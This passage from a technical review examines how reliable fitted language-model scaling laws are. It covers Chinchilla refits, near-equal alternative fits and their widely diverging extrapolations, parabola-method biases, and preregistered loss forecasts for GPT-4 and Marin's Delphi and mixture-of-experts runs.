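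Even a sound bootstrap captures only the scatter between runs, not errors from a wrong formula or a change in training recipe. It also gives little information about distant predictions unless researchers propagate its spread to them. Besiroglu and colleagues did this and found that their refit was consistent with anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 operations.

### Errors in the model sizes

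The recovered runs also depend on parameter counts that outsiders cannot check directly. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated these counts from the dimensions that Hoffmann's team listed for each model. The standard formula's results differed from the reported counts for every model, by 7.4 per cent on average and by up to 15.2 per cent. A variant that counts five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four matched the reported counts for 44 of the 50 models.

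They refitted the law with each version of the counts, using Besiroglu's code, and the constants did not change significantly. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. They then distorted the counts on purpose to see what would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes A but not α, because the factor can be absorbed into A. Adding the same number to every count distorts the fit more. The smallest model in the sweep has 42 million parameters. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and the floor from 1.57 to 1.90, and the best ratio no longer stayed constant as compute grew.

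Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla advice is robust, which is fair for the errors likely to be in the data. The estimated loss floor is less robust. An error that matters only for the smallest models can shift it by 0.1 nats or more, and the floor makes up most of a very large model's predicted loss.

### Borrowed constants and recovered parabolas

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues studied models that read the same text several times. They extended the Chinchilla law with one term that discounts repeated tokens and another that discounts parameters beyond what the unique text can support. They fitted the basic law to Hoffmann's published runs, not their own. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues refitted everything using the 182 runs that Muennighoff's team had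 released.

| Formula | R-squared, borrowed constants | R-squared, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law, 29 runs without repetition | 0.711 | 0.989 |
| Chinchilla law, all runs | 0.445 | 0.861 |
| With both extra terms, all runs | 0.791 | 0.931 |

The low R-squared on the runs without repetition was a warning, because those runs should have been easy to fit. Adding the extra terms raised R-squared on all the runs from 0.445 to 0.791, but much of that gain came from correcting the bad starting constants, so it supports the terms less strongly than it appears to. After the refit, the constant that controls the discount on parameters rose from 5.31 to 3,294, a value at which the discount disappears. Muennighoff's team had recommended smaller models that read the text more times, but the same formula with refitted constants favours larger models and fewer passes.

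Lovelace and colleagues propose a rival formula, but this part of their argument uses only Muennighoff's formula and data. They also trained models to test the formula's recommendations, with 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations. Muennighoff's formula, refitted to their own sweep, gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes over the text, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3. A 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes reached 17.7.

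In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the Llama 3 scaling fit, which used a parabola of loss against model size at each compute budget. They recovered the Llama 3 team's points from a chart by the same method as Besiroglu's group. Their parabolas gave an exponent of 0.5368 for the growth of the token count, and Meta had reported 0.537, so the extraction was evidently sound. They then fitted the full Chinchilla law to the same points and extended both fits to the budget of the 405-billion-parameter model. The parabolas gave about 60 per cent more tokens than the full law, and therefore a smaller model. If the full law is right, following the parabolas wastes 6.5 per cent of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

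When Czech and colleagues removed budgets where the runs lay mostly to one side of the minimum, or where the curve was nearly flat, the two methods agreed and almost all the estimated waste disappeared. Each parabola fits its points well enough that checking its R-squared would not have caught the problem. Nobody has trained the larger model that the full law calls for, so the waste is only an estimate, made by using one fitted formula to calculate the error in another.

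### Replacing the formula with flexible regression

Re-analysis can also test the formula itself. Barkeshli and colleagues used the 240 recovered runs to compare the Chinchilla law with two general-purpose methods that assume no formula. These were a small neural network that predicts loss from model size and token count, and kernel regression, which predicts a run's loss from the runs nearest to it. They fitted each method to a random 80 per cent of the runs, measured its error on the other 20 per cent, and repeated this with 20 different splits. Both general-purpose methods had nearly half the average squared error of the Chinchilla law.

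They also fitted a separate power law with a floor for each model size. Its mean squared error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla law's, but it uses three constants per size, while the Chinchilla law uses five in total. The exponents on tokens ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, averaging 0.41. This supports the Farseer sweep's finding that a single exponent for all sizes is too rigid, using evidence from the Chinchilla runs themselves.

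Barkeshli and colleagues suggest replacing the Chinchilla formula with regression. This is reasonable for finding the best model size within the range of a sweep, and their network gives an exponent of 0.48 for model size, close to the formula's 0.51. It is poor advice for forecasting. With a random split, nearly every held-out run lies between fitted runs, so the test measures how well a method interpolates.

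Outside the range of the data, each method's predictions depend on its built-in assumptions. The kernel Barkeshli and colleagues used fades to zero with distance, so for a model far larger than any in the sweep, the predicted loss approaches the sweep's average loss. A neural network of the type they used becomes linear in its inputs, and if those are the logarithms of size and tokens, it extrapolates log-linearly, with no floor on the loss. They saw spurious results even near the edges of the data, and trimmed the range of compute by hand in almost every case. The formula may be wrong too, but its assumption about large models is explicit, so readers can dispute it.

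Testing a fit on larger or differently shaped runs is more demanding than testing it on a random split. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* reports R-squared separately for the runs in the fit and for held-out runs. For one Chinchilla fit, R-squared is 0.986 on the fitted runs and 0.950 on the held-out runs, so the unexplained share of the variation rises from 1.4% to 5.0%.

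### What papers leave unreported

Few published scaling laws can be re-analysed in this way. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 19 released analysis code and 17 released the measured scores or the models themselves. Fifteen did not specify how they counted parameters or operations, a choice that accounts for much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann. Most reported no meaningful check of the fitted law, and the rest mainly trained a few larger models and compared them with the curve.

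Li and colleagues refitted the recovered Chinchilla runs, Porian's runs and their own models, changing one analysis choice at a time. Keeping only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 at large budgets, and keeping only those with at least 22 gave one above 22. Dropping models above 100 million parameters also changed the result substantially. Changing the error measure had a smaller effect but still produced a wide range of recommended token counts. They could not get sensible results from Kaplan's joint formula because the fits kept implying that the best amount of training text was a single token.

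Their checklist for authors has four parts:

- **The formula:** its form, its variables, the constants to fit, where it comes from, and what it assumes about how the variables interact.
- **The training runs:** how many models, of what sizes, on how much text and whether any of it repeats, how the authors counted parameters and compute, and how they chose the training settings.
- **The measurements:** which checkpoints they used, on which evaluation text, and whether they smoothed or interpolated the losses.
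- **The fit:** the measure of error, the search program and its settings, the starting points, any runs left out, and how the authors checked the result.

The Chinchilla paper would have done fairly well on this checklist, since it described its measure of error, search program and starting grid. But only the losses revealed the early stop. The checklist has an item for releasing trained models, but none for publishing a table with the size, token count and final loss of every run. For a sweep of 400 models, that table would fill a few pages and let any reader plot the residuals.

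## Simulated data and near-equal fits

In a real sweep nobody knows the true loss curve, so a researcher can measure how far a fit misses the runs but not how far it misses the true curve at a larger scale. In a simulation the researcher chooses the true curve, calculates the losses for a set of runs, optionally adds random noise, and fits the results with an ordinary fitting program. The researcher can then measure the fit's error at any scale, including scales too expensive to train at. Repeating the simulation with new noise shows how often the program gets the curve wrong, and leaving the noise out isolates errors caused by the method itself.

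### Constants that trade off

A power law with a floor looks nearly straight over a short range, so data from that range determine only its height and slope well. Changes in its three constants can therefore offset one another.

The table, calculated for this report, shows the size of the effect. The data are five exact losses between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, taken from the one-billion-parameter curve in the earlier examples, which has a floor of 2.174. Each row sets the floor to a chosen value and fits the coefficient and exponent by least squares.

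| Floor | Coefficient | Exponent | Largest miss on the five points | Forecast at 1 trillion tokens | Forecast at 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | 38 | 0.166 | 0.008 | 2.185 | 2.063 |
| 2.00 | 139 | 0.235 | 0.005 | 2.213 | 2.124 |
| 2.174 (true) | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0 | 2.259 | 2.211 |
| 2.25 | 26,000 | 0.483 | 0.005 | 2.292 | 2.264 |

A lower floor leaves more loss for training to remove, and a smaller exponent removes it more slowly, so a curve with both can pass through nearly the same points. No fit in the table misses a point by more than 0.008 nats, whereas Kaplan's team saw repeated runs differ by 0.02 nats or more. At ten trillion tokens the forecasts differ by 0.20 nats, equivalent to perplexities of 7.9 and 9.6.

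The same pattern appears in real runs. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted the Chinchilla law separately to models trained with five optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters. The fitted floor was 2.11 for AdamW, the usual choice, and 1.80 for Scion, a newer optimiser. The model-size exponent fell from 0.49 to 0.34 and the token exponent from 0.38 to 0.24. If the floor measured the unpredictability of the text, it should not depend on the optimiser. When they removed one run at a time and refitted, AdamW's coefficient A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, yet the fitted curves hardly moved. They now take the floor, coefficients and exponents from the AdamW runs and fit only two efficiency factors for each other optimiser. This makes comparisons steadier, but any error in the AdamW constants carries over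 to the fits for the other optimisers.

The choice of error measure can also shift the fitted constants along this trade-off. When Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs, squared error gave a floor of 1.905 and exponents of 0.351 and 0.459, while the Huber loss gave a floor of 1.827 and exponents of 0.324 and 0.408.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, drew independent samples of 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data, but their floors and long extrapolations varied greatly. Fitting the floor differently can also change which of two designs appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. The older placement appeared better at sizes beyond those tested when each design had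 its own fitted floor, but the newer one stayed ahead when both shared a floor.

### The set of fits close to the best one

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), working at Google DeepMind, looked for every good fit instead of only the best one. They scored each curve by its fitting loss, which a fitting program is designed to minimise and which is separate from the language model's own loss. For the Chinchilla procedure, the fitting loss is the average, over all runs, of a Huber penalty on the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured language-model losses.

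Researchers usually search from many starting points and keep the constants with the lowest fitting loss they find. This result does not show how far that loss is above the true minimum, or whether very different constants would fit almost as well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the name Rashomon effect for cases where very different models fit almost equally well, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set of all fits whose loss is within a chosen amount of the minimum is often called the Rashomon set.

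To search it, Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, a technique that rules out whole regions of possible constants at once. They first rewrite the law so that every constant pushes the prediction in the same direction:

L = E + C × r^s.

Here C is the loss above the floor at the smallest run, r is e raised to minus the exponent, and s is the natural logarithm of how many times larger a run is than the smallest one. Raising E, C or r can now only raise a predicted loss within the data. The search then goes as follows:

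1. Start with a box containing every allowed combination of constants, from the lowest to the highest value of each.
2. Calculate the predicted loss of every run at the box's lowest corner and at its highest corner. Every fit inside the box must predict something in between.
3. Compare these intervals with the measurements. If the interval for a run goes from 2.40 to 2.55 and the measured loss is 2.63, every fit in the box misses that run by at least 0.08. Averaging the penalties for these unavoidable misses gives a score that no fit in the box can beat.
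4. Score the corners as fits in their own right, and keep the best fit found so far.
5. Throw away any box whose unbeatable score is worse than the best fit. Cut the most promising remaining box in half and repeat from step 2.
6. Stop when the best fit scores within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes.

The bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, and Mlodozeniec and Frei prove that the search always ends. When it does, the returned fit is guaranteed to be within the tolerance of the best fit in the starting box.

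A second search finds the highest forecast among the near-best fits. It ranks the boxes by the highest loss they could predict at a target scale, discards boxes that contain no near-best fit, and stops when every fit in the top-ranked box is close enough to the minimum. Repeating the search with the ranking reversed finds the lowest forecast. The range between the two contains the forecast of every near-best fit. Both guarantees hold only for the chosen formula and the starting box.

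### A 74.6-fold gap between two fits

Mlodozeniec and Frei simulated ten runs spanning 10^17 to 10^21 operations, with 2 per cent random noise, and fitted loss against compute using a power law with a floor. They found two fits whose fitting losses differ by less than 0.12 per cent, both within 1 per cent of the minimum. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differ by a factor of 74.6.

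The 1 per cent tolerance is a share of the minimum fitting loss, which was about 5.9 × 10^−5, so it equals about 6 × 10^−7. The forecasts can still differ from each other, and from the truth, by more than 1 per cent. The 1 per cent is also not a confidence level, because the set includes every fit under the threshold with no indication of which are more probable.

They built the example to show the effect, and it is an extreme one. The true curve is two power laws joined at 1.7 × 10^18 operations, with an exponent of 0.47 below the join and 0.33 above it. The fitted formula cannot match this curve, which has no floor, and has to treat the bend as the approach to one. The published minimum implies that even the best fit misses the runs by about 6 per cent on average, three times the size of the added noise. Repeating a few runs would show that the misses were too large to be chance. The simulated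 loss also falls from about 9.4 to 0.3 over the range, far more steeply than in real sweeps, so 74.6 is not an estimate for language models.

### Four published sweeps

The same paper tests four real sweeps: 149 runs from Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters, 81 from Delphi (an open project that successfully forecast much larger runs), 123 recovered from the Chinchilla charts, and 133 recovered from Meta's Llama 3 report. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the five-constant Chinchilla law to each sweep in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other constants that fit at least as well, and kept the sets that forecast the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the sweep's largest compute and 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these two fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the sweep.

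Unlike the simulated range, these ranges use the fitting loss that the standard program reached as their threshold. The certified search showed that this loss was between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum. A higher threshold admits more alternative fits, so a better search would narrow each range. Using 32,768 starting points generally narrowed the ranges, but on the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points found a better fit than 3,125 did.

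A local search found the extremes without proving that they were global, so the true ranges at those thresholds may be wider than reported, but not narrower. Proving it at such small tolerances, for a law with five constants, would have exceeded the computing budget. The sweeps also have only one run per setting, so the analysis treats each measured loss as exact. There is good evidence that many different sets of constants fit these sweeps about equally well, but weaker evidence of how wide the range would be after the best possible fit.

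The disagreement also looks larger as a ratio of compute than as a difference in loss. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, the loss above the floor at Chinchilla's own size is about 0.16 nats. Fourteen times more compute would lower the loss by about 0.06 nats, and 146 times more by about 0.09. Differences of that size matter to a developer choosing between designs, and matter more to a forecaster who uses the curve to estimate the compute needed to reach a target loss.

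### Parabolas that miss the minimum

The Rashomon set is the set of fits that are almost equally good, and it can contain many. The parabola method, which Hoffmann's and Meta's teams used to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, has a different problem, which Czech and colleagues showed by simulating runs without noise.

They first simulated a Chinchilla law with both exponents equal to 0.31, using five budgets with 15 model sizes each, centred on the true best size. The method recovered the right answer almost exactly. They then changed the conditions one at a time and found three causes of error.

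When the exponents for model size and tokens differ, the U-shaped curve rises faster on one side than the other. A fitted parabola is symmetric, so its lowest point is shifted from the true one. The shift is the same at every budget, so the growth exponent is still correct, but every predicted best size is wrong by the same percentage.

A parabola approximates the curve well only near its minimum. If the exponents are unequal, including much smaller and much larger models in the fit moves the parabola's lowest point further from the curve's true minimum.

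**Off-centre runs.** Researchers choose their model sizes before they know which size is best. If they aim too high by the same factor at every budget, the predicted sizes are wrong by a fixed percentage. If that factor grows with the budget, the growth exponent is wrong too, and the error increases the further they extrapolate.

The table gives Czech and colleagues' published figures for the error in the predicted best token count at 10^24 operations, a thousand times the largest simulated budget. "Off-centre" runs are centred on three times the best token count.

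| Centre of the runs | Range around the centre | Equal exponents | Chinchilla's exponents | One exponent three times the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the best size | 2× either way | 0 | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| On the best size | 16× either way | 0 | −5.1% | −23.1% |
| Off-centre at every budget | 2× either way | +4.0% | +7.1% | +19.2% |
| Off-centre at every budget | 16× either way | +1.5% | +0.2% | −2.4% |
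| Drifting off-centre as budgets grow | 2× either way | +6.1% | +11.6% | +34.6% |
| Drifting off-centre as budgets grow | 16× either way | +1.7% | +3.1% | +14.0% |

A narrow range limits the error from unequal exponents but makes off-centre runs more harmful, so no single width is safe. The 0.2 per cent in the fourth row results from two errors that happen to cancel.

For text models with exponents like Chinchilla's, most of these errors are modest. Czech and colleagues estimate that the Llama 3 parabolas would waste 6.5 per cent of the training budget, and these errors explain little of that. In their simulation of a sweep with Llama 3's nearly equal exponents and a drifting centre, the waste was only 0.2 per cent, or $39,000. The rest must come from features of the real runs that the simulation left out, such as more lopsided sampling or noise. Noise is a plausible contributor because,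 even in simulations with equal exponents and perfect centring, the parabola method's estimate of the growth exponent had about eight times the variance of a direct fit to the full law. For two models that handle images or audio as well as text, whose exponents differ more, the simulated waste was 8 and 10 per cent.

Their replacement, called variable projection with non-negative least squares, fits the full Chinchilla law by searching only over its two exponents. Once the exponents are fixed, the law is a weighted sum of known quantities, so ordinary least squares gives the best floor and coefficients exactly. The program tries a 32-by-32 grid of exponent pairs and refines the best one. In one example, the fitting error in a direct search over all five constants curved 3.5 × 10^11 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest, and the flattest directions were the two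 coefficients. When the search covered only the exponents, the ratio was about 11.

Czech and colleagues then compared methods on noisy data with unequal exponents and drifting centres, conditions chosen to be hard for parabolas, making 9,216 fits with each method. The worst error in the growth exponent for model size was 716 per cent for parabolas, 44 per cent for a direct fit in Hoffmann's style and 34 per cent for the new method. The shortcut relies on squared error in the loss itself, and does not carry over directly to the log-based Huber penalty that most scaling papers use. Mlodozeniec and Frei report informally that the log-based penalty extrapolates better. Although the method finds the best constants efficiently, the data still determine the coefficients poorly, and the program returns one of many near-equal fits.

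### What better practice can fix

Publishing the highest and lowest forecasts among near-best fits gives readers far more information than publishing one curve and an R-squared. The tolerance for counting a fit as near-best should reflect the noise in the runs, since a fixed 1 per cent has no statistical meaning. A related measure, the bootstrap interval, shows how the fit varies when the runs vary. Any such band also depends on what the researchers hold fixed. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) plots a simulated 90 per cent band that widens with distance from the data, but the band assumes a known floor, and estimating the floor adds uncertainty.

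In the first example, the fit with a floor of 2.00 missed the points between 10 and 100 billion tokens by at most 0.005 nats. If the five points cover 1 to 100 billion tokens instead, the best fit with that floor misses by up to 0.027 nats, which is enough to reject it if the measurements are careful. Lourie and colleagues likewise expect a few well-separated scales to be more informative than many close together, but they add that small models need extensive tuning first. The law was not reliably visible with 16 combinations of training settings per scale but was accurate with 256.

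The ratio of tokens to parameters also needs to vary, so that the fit can separate the effect of model size from that of training tokens. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* compares runs at 12 fairly similar ratios with a grid that varies size and tokens independently, using models of 5 to 77 million parameters. The similar-ratio runs had a higher R-squared than the grid on the fitted data (0.985 against 0.953) but a lower one on held-out data (0.837 against 0.932). In larger sweeps released by other groups, grid-like subsets of the same size did better in only about half of the comparisons, so the benefit is less certain outside the small models.

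Training the same model with several random seeds makes it possible to run NIST's test for a wrong formula, and averaging the losses from four seeds halves the noise.

Limited compute can also be used for the runs that best distinguish between the rival curves. *Spend Less, Fit Better* keeps several plausible fits at once and scores each possible run by how much it should narrow the spread of their predictions at the target scale, taking into account the compute the run needs. Across 65 fitting problems, this method often came close to the accuracy of a fit to all the runs while using about 10 per cent of the compute.

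These remedies all assume that the researcher has chosen the right formula. Czech and colleagues assume the Chinchilla law, as does anyone who reports the range of its near-best fits. In the simulated case with the 74.6-fold gap, the true loss falls outside the certified range. At 300 times the largest run, the range across all fits within 1 per cent of the minimum is 0.120 to 0.239, but the formula that generated the data gives a loss of 0.045.

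## Forecasts tested on larger training runs

A held-out test compares a fitted curve with runs left out of the fit, and its difficulty depends on which runs those are. A random split, such as the one Barkeshli and colleagues used, mostly tests interpolation. Forecasters need a harder split, with the curve fitted only to small runs and tested on runs with far more compute.

### Forecasts registered before the run

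Researchers who score a forecast after the large run has finished already know the measured loss when they choose a formula, an error measure, a set of starting points and which runs to leave out. These choices can change a distant forecast substantially. In the earlier example, fits of nearly equal quality gave forecasts from 2.06 to 2.26 nats at ten trillion tokens. A researcher who knows that the measured loss was 2.21 can find good reasons to prefer the analysis that gives 2.21, without intending to cheat.

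A registered forecast is one that a team publishes, with a date, before the target run produces its result. A useful registration gives the predicted loss, the text on which the team will measure it, the planned model size and token count, and the miss that would count as a failure. Registration prevents the analyst from choosing a formula to suit the outcome, and medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason. It doesn't improve the formula, and it cannot prevent the team from changing the run partway through, which has happened.

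### What a small error in loss is worth

Most of these tests report the same relative error that Choshen and colleagues used, which is called the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) when averaged over several runs. Unlike R-squared, it does not depend on how widely the test runs are spread, so it has the same meaning however many runs there are. However, it divides the error by the whole loss. Most of a large model's loss is the floor, which no amount of training removes, so a serious error can be a tiny percentage.

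A better guide is the amount of extra text that would lower the loss by the size of the error. If R is the reducible loss, ε the error and β the exponent on tokens, the required multiple of the text is

[R / (R − ε)]^(1/β).

The table applies this to the one-billion-parameter worked curve, with an error of 0.02 nats.

| Training tokens | Loss | 0.02 nats as a share of the loss | Text needed to lower the loss by 0.02 nats |
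|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.238 | 0.6% | 5% more |
| 10 billion | 2.632 | 0.8% | 13% more |
| 100 billion | 2.371 | 0.8% | 34% more |
| 1 trillion | 2.259 | 0.9% | 2.1 times as much |
| 10 trillion | 2.211 | 0.9% | 8.7 times as much |

The relative error hardly changes from row to row, but the amount of training text it is equivalent to grows from negligible to very large. At a trillion tokens, a forecast that is 0.02 nats too low equals the loss the model would reach with twice the text.

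A given percentage error in loss corresponds to a smaller multiple of compute when the model grows along with its training text, because the reducible loss then shrinks more slowly. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, a model with 25 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.03 nats, of which 0.22 is reducible. At that size, a 1 per cent error in loss is equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute. Figures in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, imply a similar rate. About ten times more compute lowered the loss from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte, a fall of 4 per cent. If the loss fell evenly with the logarithm of compute, each 1 per cent fall took about 1.8 times the compute.

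### GPT-4 and the 104-model testbed

The best-known forecast of a large run is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report describes fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, none of which had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extending the curve to GPT-4. GPT-4's measured loss on a private collection of code fell very close to the curve. The forecast is hard to check because OpenAI presented it as a chart, with GPT-4's compute set to 1, and did not publish the runs behind it. OpenAI also said it planned to register forecasts before later large runs.

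In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They studied over-training, which means training a model on more text than is compute-optimal so that a smaller, cheaper model reaches a given quality. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while Meta's smallest Llama 2 model was trained on about 290.

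They assumed that the two exponents in the Chinchilla law are equal. With C for compute and M for tokens per parameter, the law then becomes

L = E + (a M^η + b M^(−η)) / C^η,

where η is half the shared exponent. Changing M moves the curve up or down but does not change the exponent, so the reducible losses should form parallel lines on log-log axes, one line for each value of M. The team saw nearly parallel lines for values from 20 to 640.

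Gadre and colleagues fitted the four constants to only five runs, none with more than 411 million parameters. Four of the runs had 20 tokens per parameter and one had 320. A formula with four constants can fit five points closely even if it is wrong, so R-squared would have been useless as evidence, and the evidence comes entirely from the larger runs. The first larger run had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter. The second had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. Gadre and colleagues put both at about 300 times the compute used for the fit, though the 6ND formula gives about 315 for the first and 240 for the second. The fitted law predicted each loss to within 0.7 per cent. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, lowering the second model's loss by 0.7 per cent would take about 28 per cent more compute.

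Predicting two quite different targets from one fit to small models is impressive, but the forecasters did not choose their data without seeing the results. They first trained 435 small models to find good settings, kept those with the lowest loss for their compute, and removed a group that did better than the trend. From the rest they picked four that tracked the whole set, and their chart of this step also showed the measured losses of larger models close to the line. They had a reasonable explanation for the removed group's lower loss, which was that it had taken more training steps than its neighbours, but it is safer to make such decisions before the results are known.

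They also looked for conditions under which the scaling law fails. Losses departed from the trend when models were trained on only five tokens per parameter. When they trained models on C4, which is filtered to English, and predicted the loss on computer code, the errors were often high. Predictions for German text remained accurate, which surprised them. A scaling law therefore applies to a specific pair of training and evaluation texts, and a good forecast for one pair gives limited assurance about another.

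### Delphi

Delphi is a set of models from Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University and now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena. The team wrote a recipe that turns a compute budget into a complete training plan, trained models at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations, and fitted a scaling law to the smaller ones. The team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the largest model has 24.96 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, and the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss. The fit used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted.

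The training recipe partly explains this result. All the models share one network design, one tokenizer and one mix of web text, code and mathematics. An optimiser called AdamH keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed at its starting value, so the recipe uses no weight decay, which would otherwise need tuning at each scale. Longer runs use lower learning rates, scaled in proportion to the token count raised to the power −0.3, relative to a reference run of 2.5 billion tokens. For the largest run, this factor alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth of its reference value. The recipe therefore adjusts in advance for the kind of drift in settings that gave Kaplan's team a smooth trend with the wrong slope.

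The sweep also includes runs far from the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. One model that Marin released from it has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only seven billion tokens, about one token per parameter, compared with 25 for the target. Such runs help the fit separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text.

The refitted Chinchilla constants give some idea of how difficult the forecast is. Under them, loss falls from about 2.42 to 2.03 nats over a 300-fold increase in compute ending at a model of this size. A forecast that assumed no improvement would be 19 per cent too high. An error of 0.2 per cent is about a hundredth of the fall, equal to the improvement expected from roughly 11 per cent more compute.

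This one forecast does not show that the method is normally so accurate. Kaplan's team put the variation between repeated runs as high as 0.05 nats, about 2.5 per cent of a loss of 2.03, so a miss of 0.004 nats probably involved some luck unless the Delphi recipe is much less noisy. If a method's errors follow a bell curve, about one forecast in six will land within 0.2 per cent when the standard deviation is 1 per cent, and about one in 19 when it is 3 per cent. A single hit therefore makes large typical errors unlikely but does little to distinguish between small ones. The Marin team also trained held-out models at 10^21 and 10^22 operations, with several random seeds, and the errors on those would be better evidence of the typical miss than the headline figure.

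The forecast's success is more striking because Mlodozeniec and Frei's fits to Delphi runs, which matched the data almost equally well, disagreed by at least a factor of 14 in compute when extrapolated the same distance. A forecast based on the data alone could have been poor, so the test also supports the team's choice of formula and runs.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page, covers a later stage of the project called midtraining, a further period of training on a more specialised mix of text. The page fits curves to the smaller runs and holds out those at 10^21 and 10^22 operations. Readers can change the compute cutoff for the runs used in the fit. Lowering it to 2 × 10^20 operations makes the held-out predictions worse, and at lower cutoffs the fit breaks down. A log-log fit with no floor predicts losses that are too low at very large compute, as it did in the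 worked example.

### Marin's later registered forecasts

The team then tried the same thing on a different kind of model, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has far more parameters than it uses on any one token, and compute depends on the active ones. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered forecast, a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active.

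Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the run ended within 1 per cent of the forecast, or 0.023 nats. An automated summary attached to Liang's post describes the run as beating its forecast. A lower loss is good for the developer, but a loss 0.02 nats below the forecast is as large a forecasting error as one 0.02 nats above it. Whether an error of 1 per cent is acceptable depends on the decision. If the Chinchilla constants are a fair guide to a mixture-of-experts model, a 1 per cent difference in loss at this scale is equivalent to a difference of about 1.7 times in compute. Hall puts the theoretical gain in efficiency over the Delphi recipe at 6.7 times, which is too large for such an error to hide, but the error could easily hide a 20 per cent gain.

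Snowball, a second mixture-of-experts model, has 67 billion parameters, two billion of them active, and was trained on ten trillion tokens. Dial (2026) says in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that Snowball also finished within 1 per cent of its loss target. The team changed the mix of training text during the run, and Dial warns against comparing Snowball's training loss with that of the 129-billion-parameter model, because Snowball was trained on more code, which is easier to predict.

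With Delphi, this makes three close results. A method whose errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 3 per cent would do this well on three runs about once in 280 attempts. The errors are probably not fully independent, since one team made all three forecasts with related recipes, but typical errors of several per cent now look improbable for this team's own designs.

The largest forecast is a less clean test. Marin's newest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and finished training on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that it had publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts, from runs 300 times smaller. According to Huxiu's Chinese news report *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the team fitted loss against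 compute on four models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1 per cent of the final run's compute.

Open Athena described the prediction as a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during the run. Dial's chart of the loss marks two changes to the data mix and two increases in the length of the passages the model reads. These changes were sensible ways to build a better model, but they make the forecast harder to test. If the final result is better than the forecast, the changes may be the reason, and if it matches, their benefit may have hidden an error in the forecast. Only a worse result would clearly count against the forecast. Registering a new forecast at each change would have made the test clearer.

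### R-squared beside forecast error

Marin's tests cover one recipe and a few target runs. In *Skaling*, dated August 2026, four researchers at Meta tested whole formulas over a wide range of shapes and reported R-squared alongside the forecast error. They used two grids of finished runs, the Farseer sweep and a grid they trained themselves. Their own grid has 134 runs, with 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens.

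The Meta team started from the Chinchilla law's assumption that the effects of model size N and amount of training text D on the loss L are additive. For any law of the form L = f(N) + g(D) + E, the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of more text changes with model size, is zero everywhere. The team estimated this derivative on the Farseer runs without assuming a scaling formula, by fitting a small curved surface to the neighbours of each run. It was nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative, which means that more text generally helps a large model more than a small one. The Farseer team had reached the same conclusion from these runs.

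They restored the interaction with one extra constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

At k = 1, this formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. For k below 1, the mixed derivative is negative, as in the data. Fits on both grids gave k between 0.31 and 0.45. Kaplan's joint formula also raises a sum to a power, but it has no loss floor and ties the inner exponents together.

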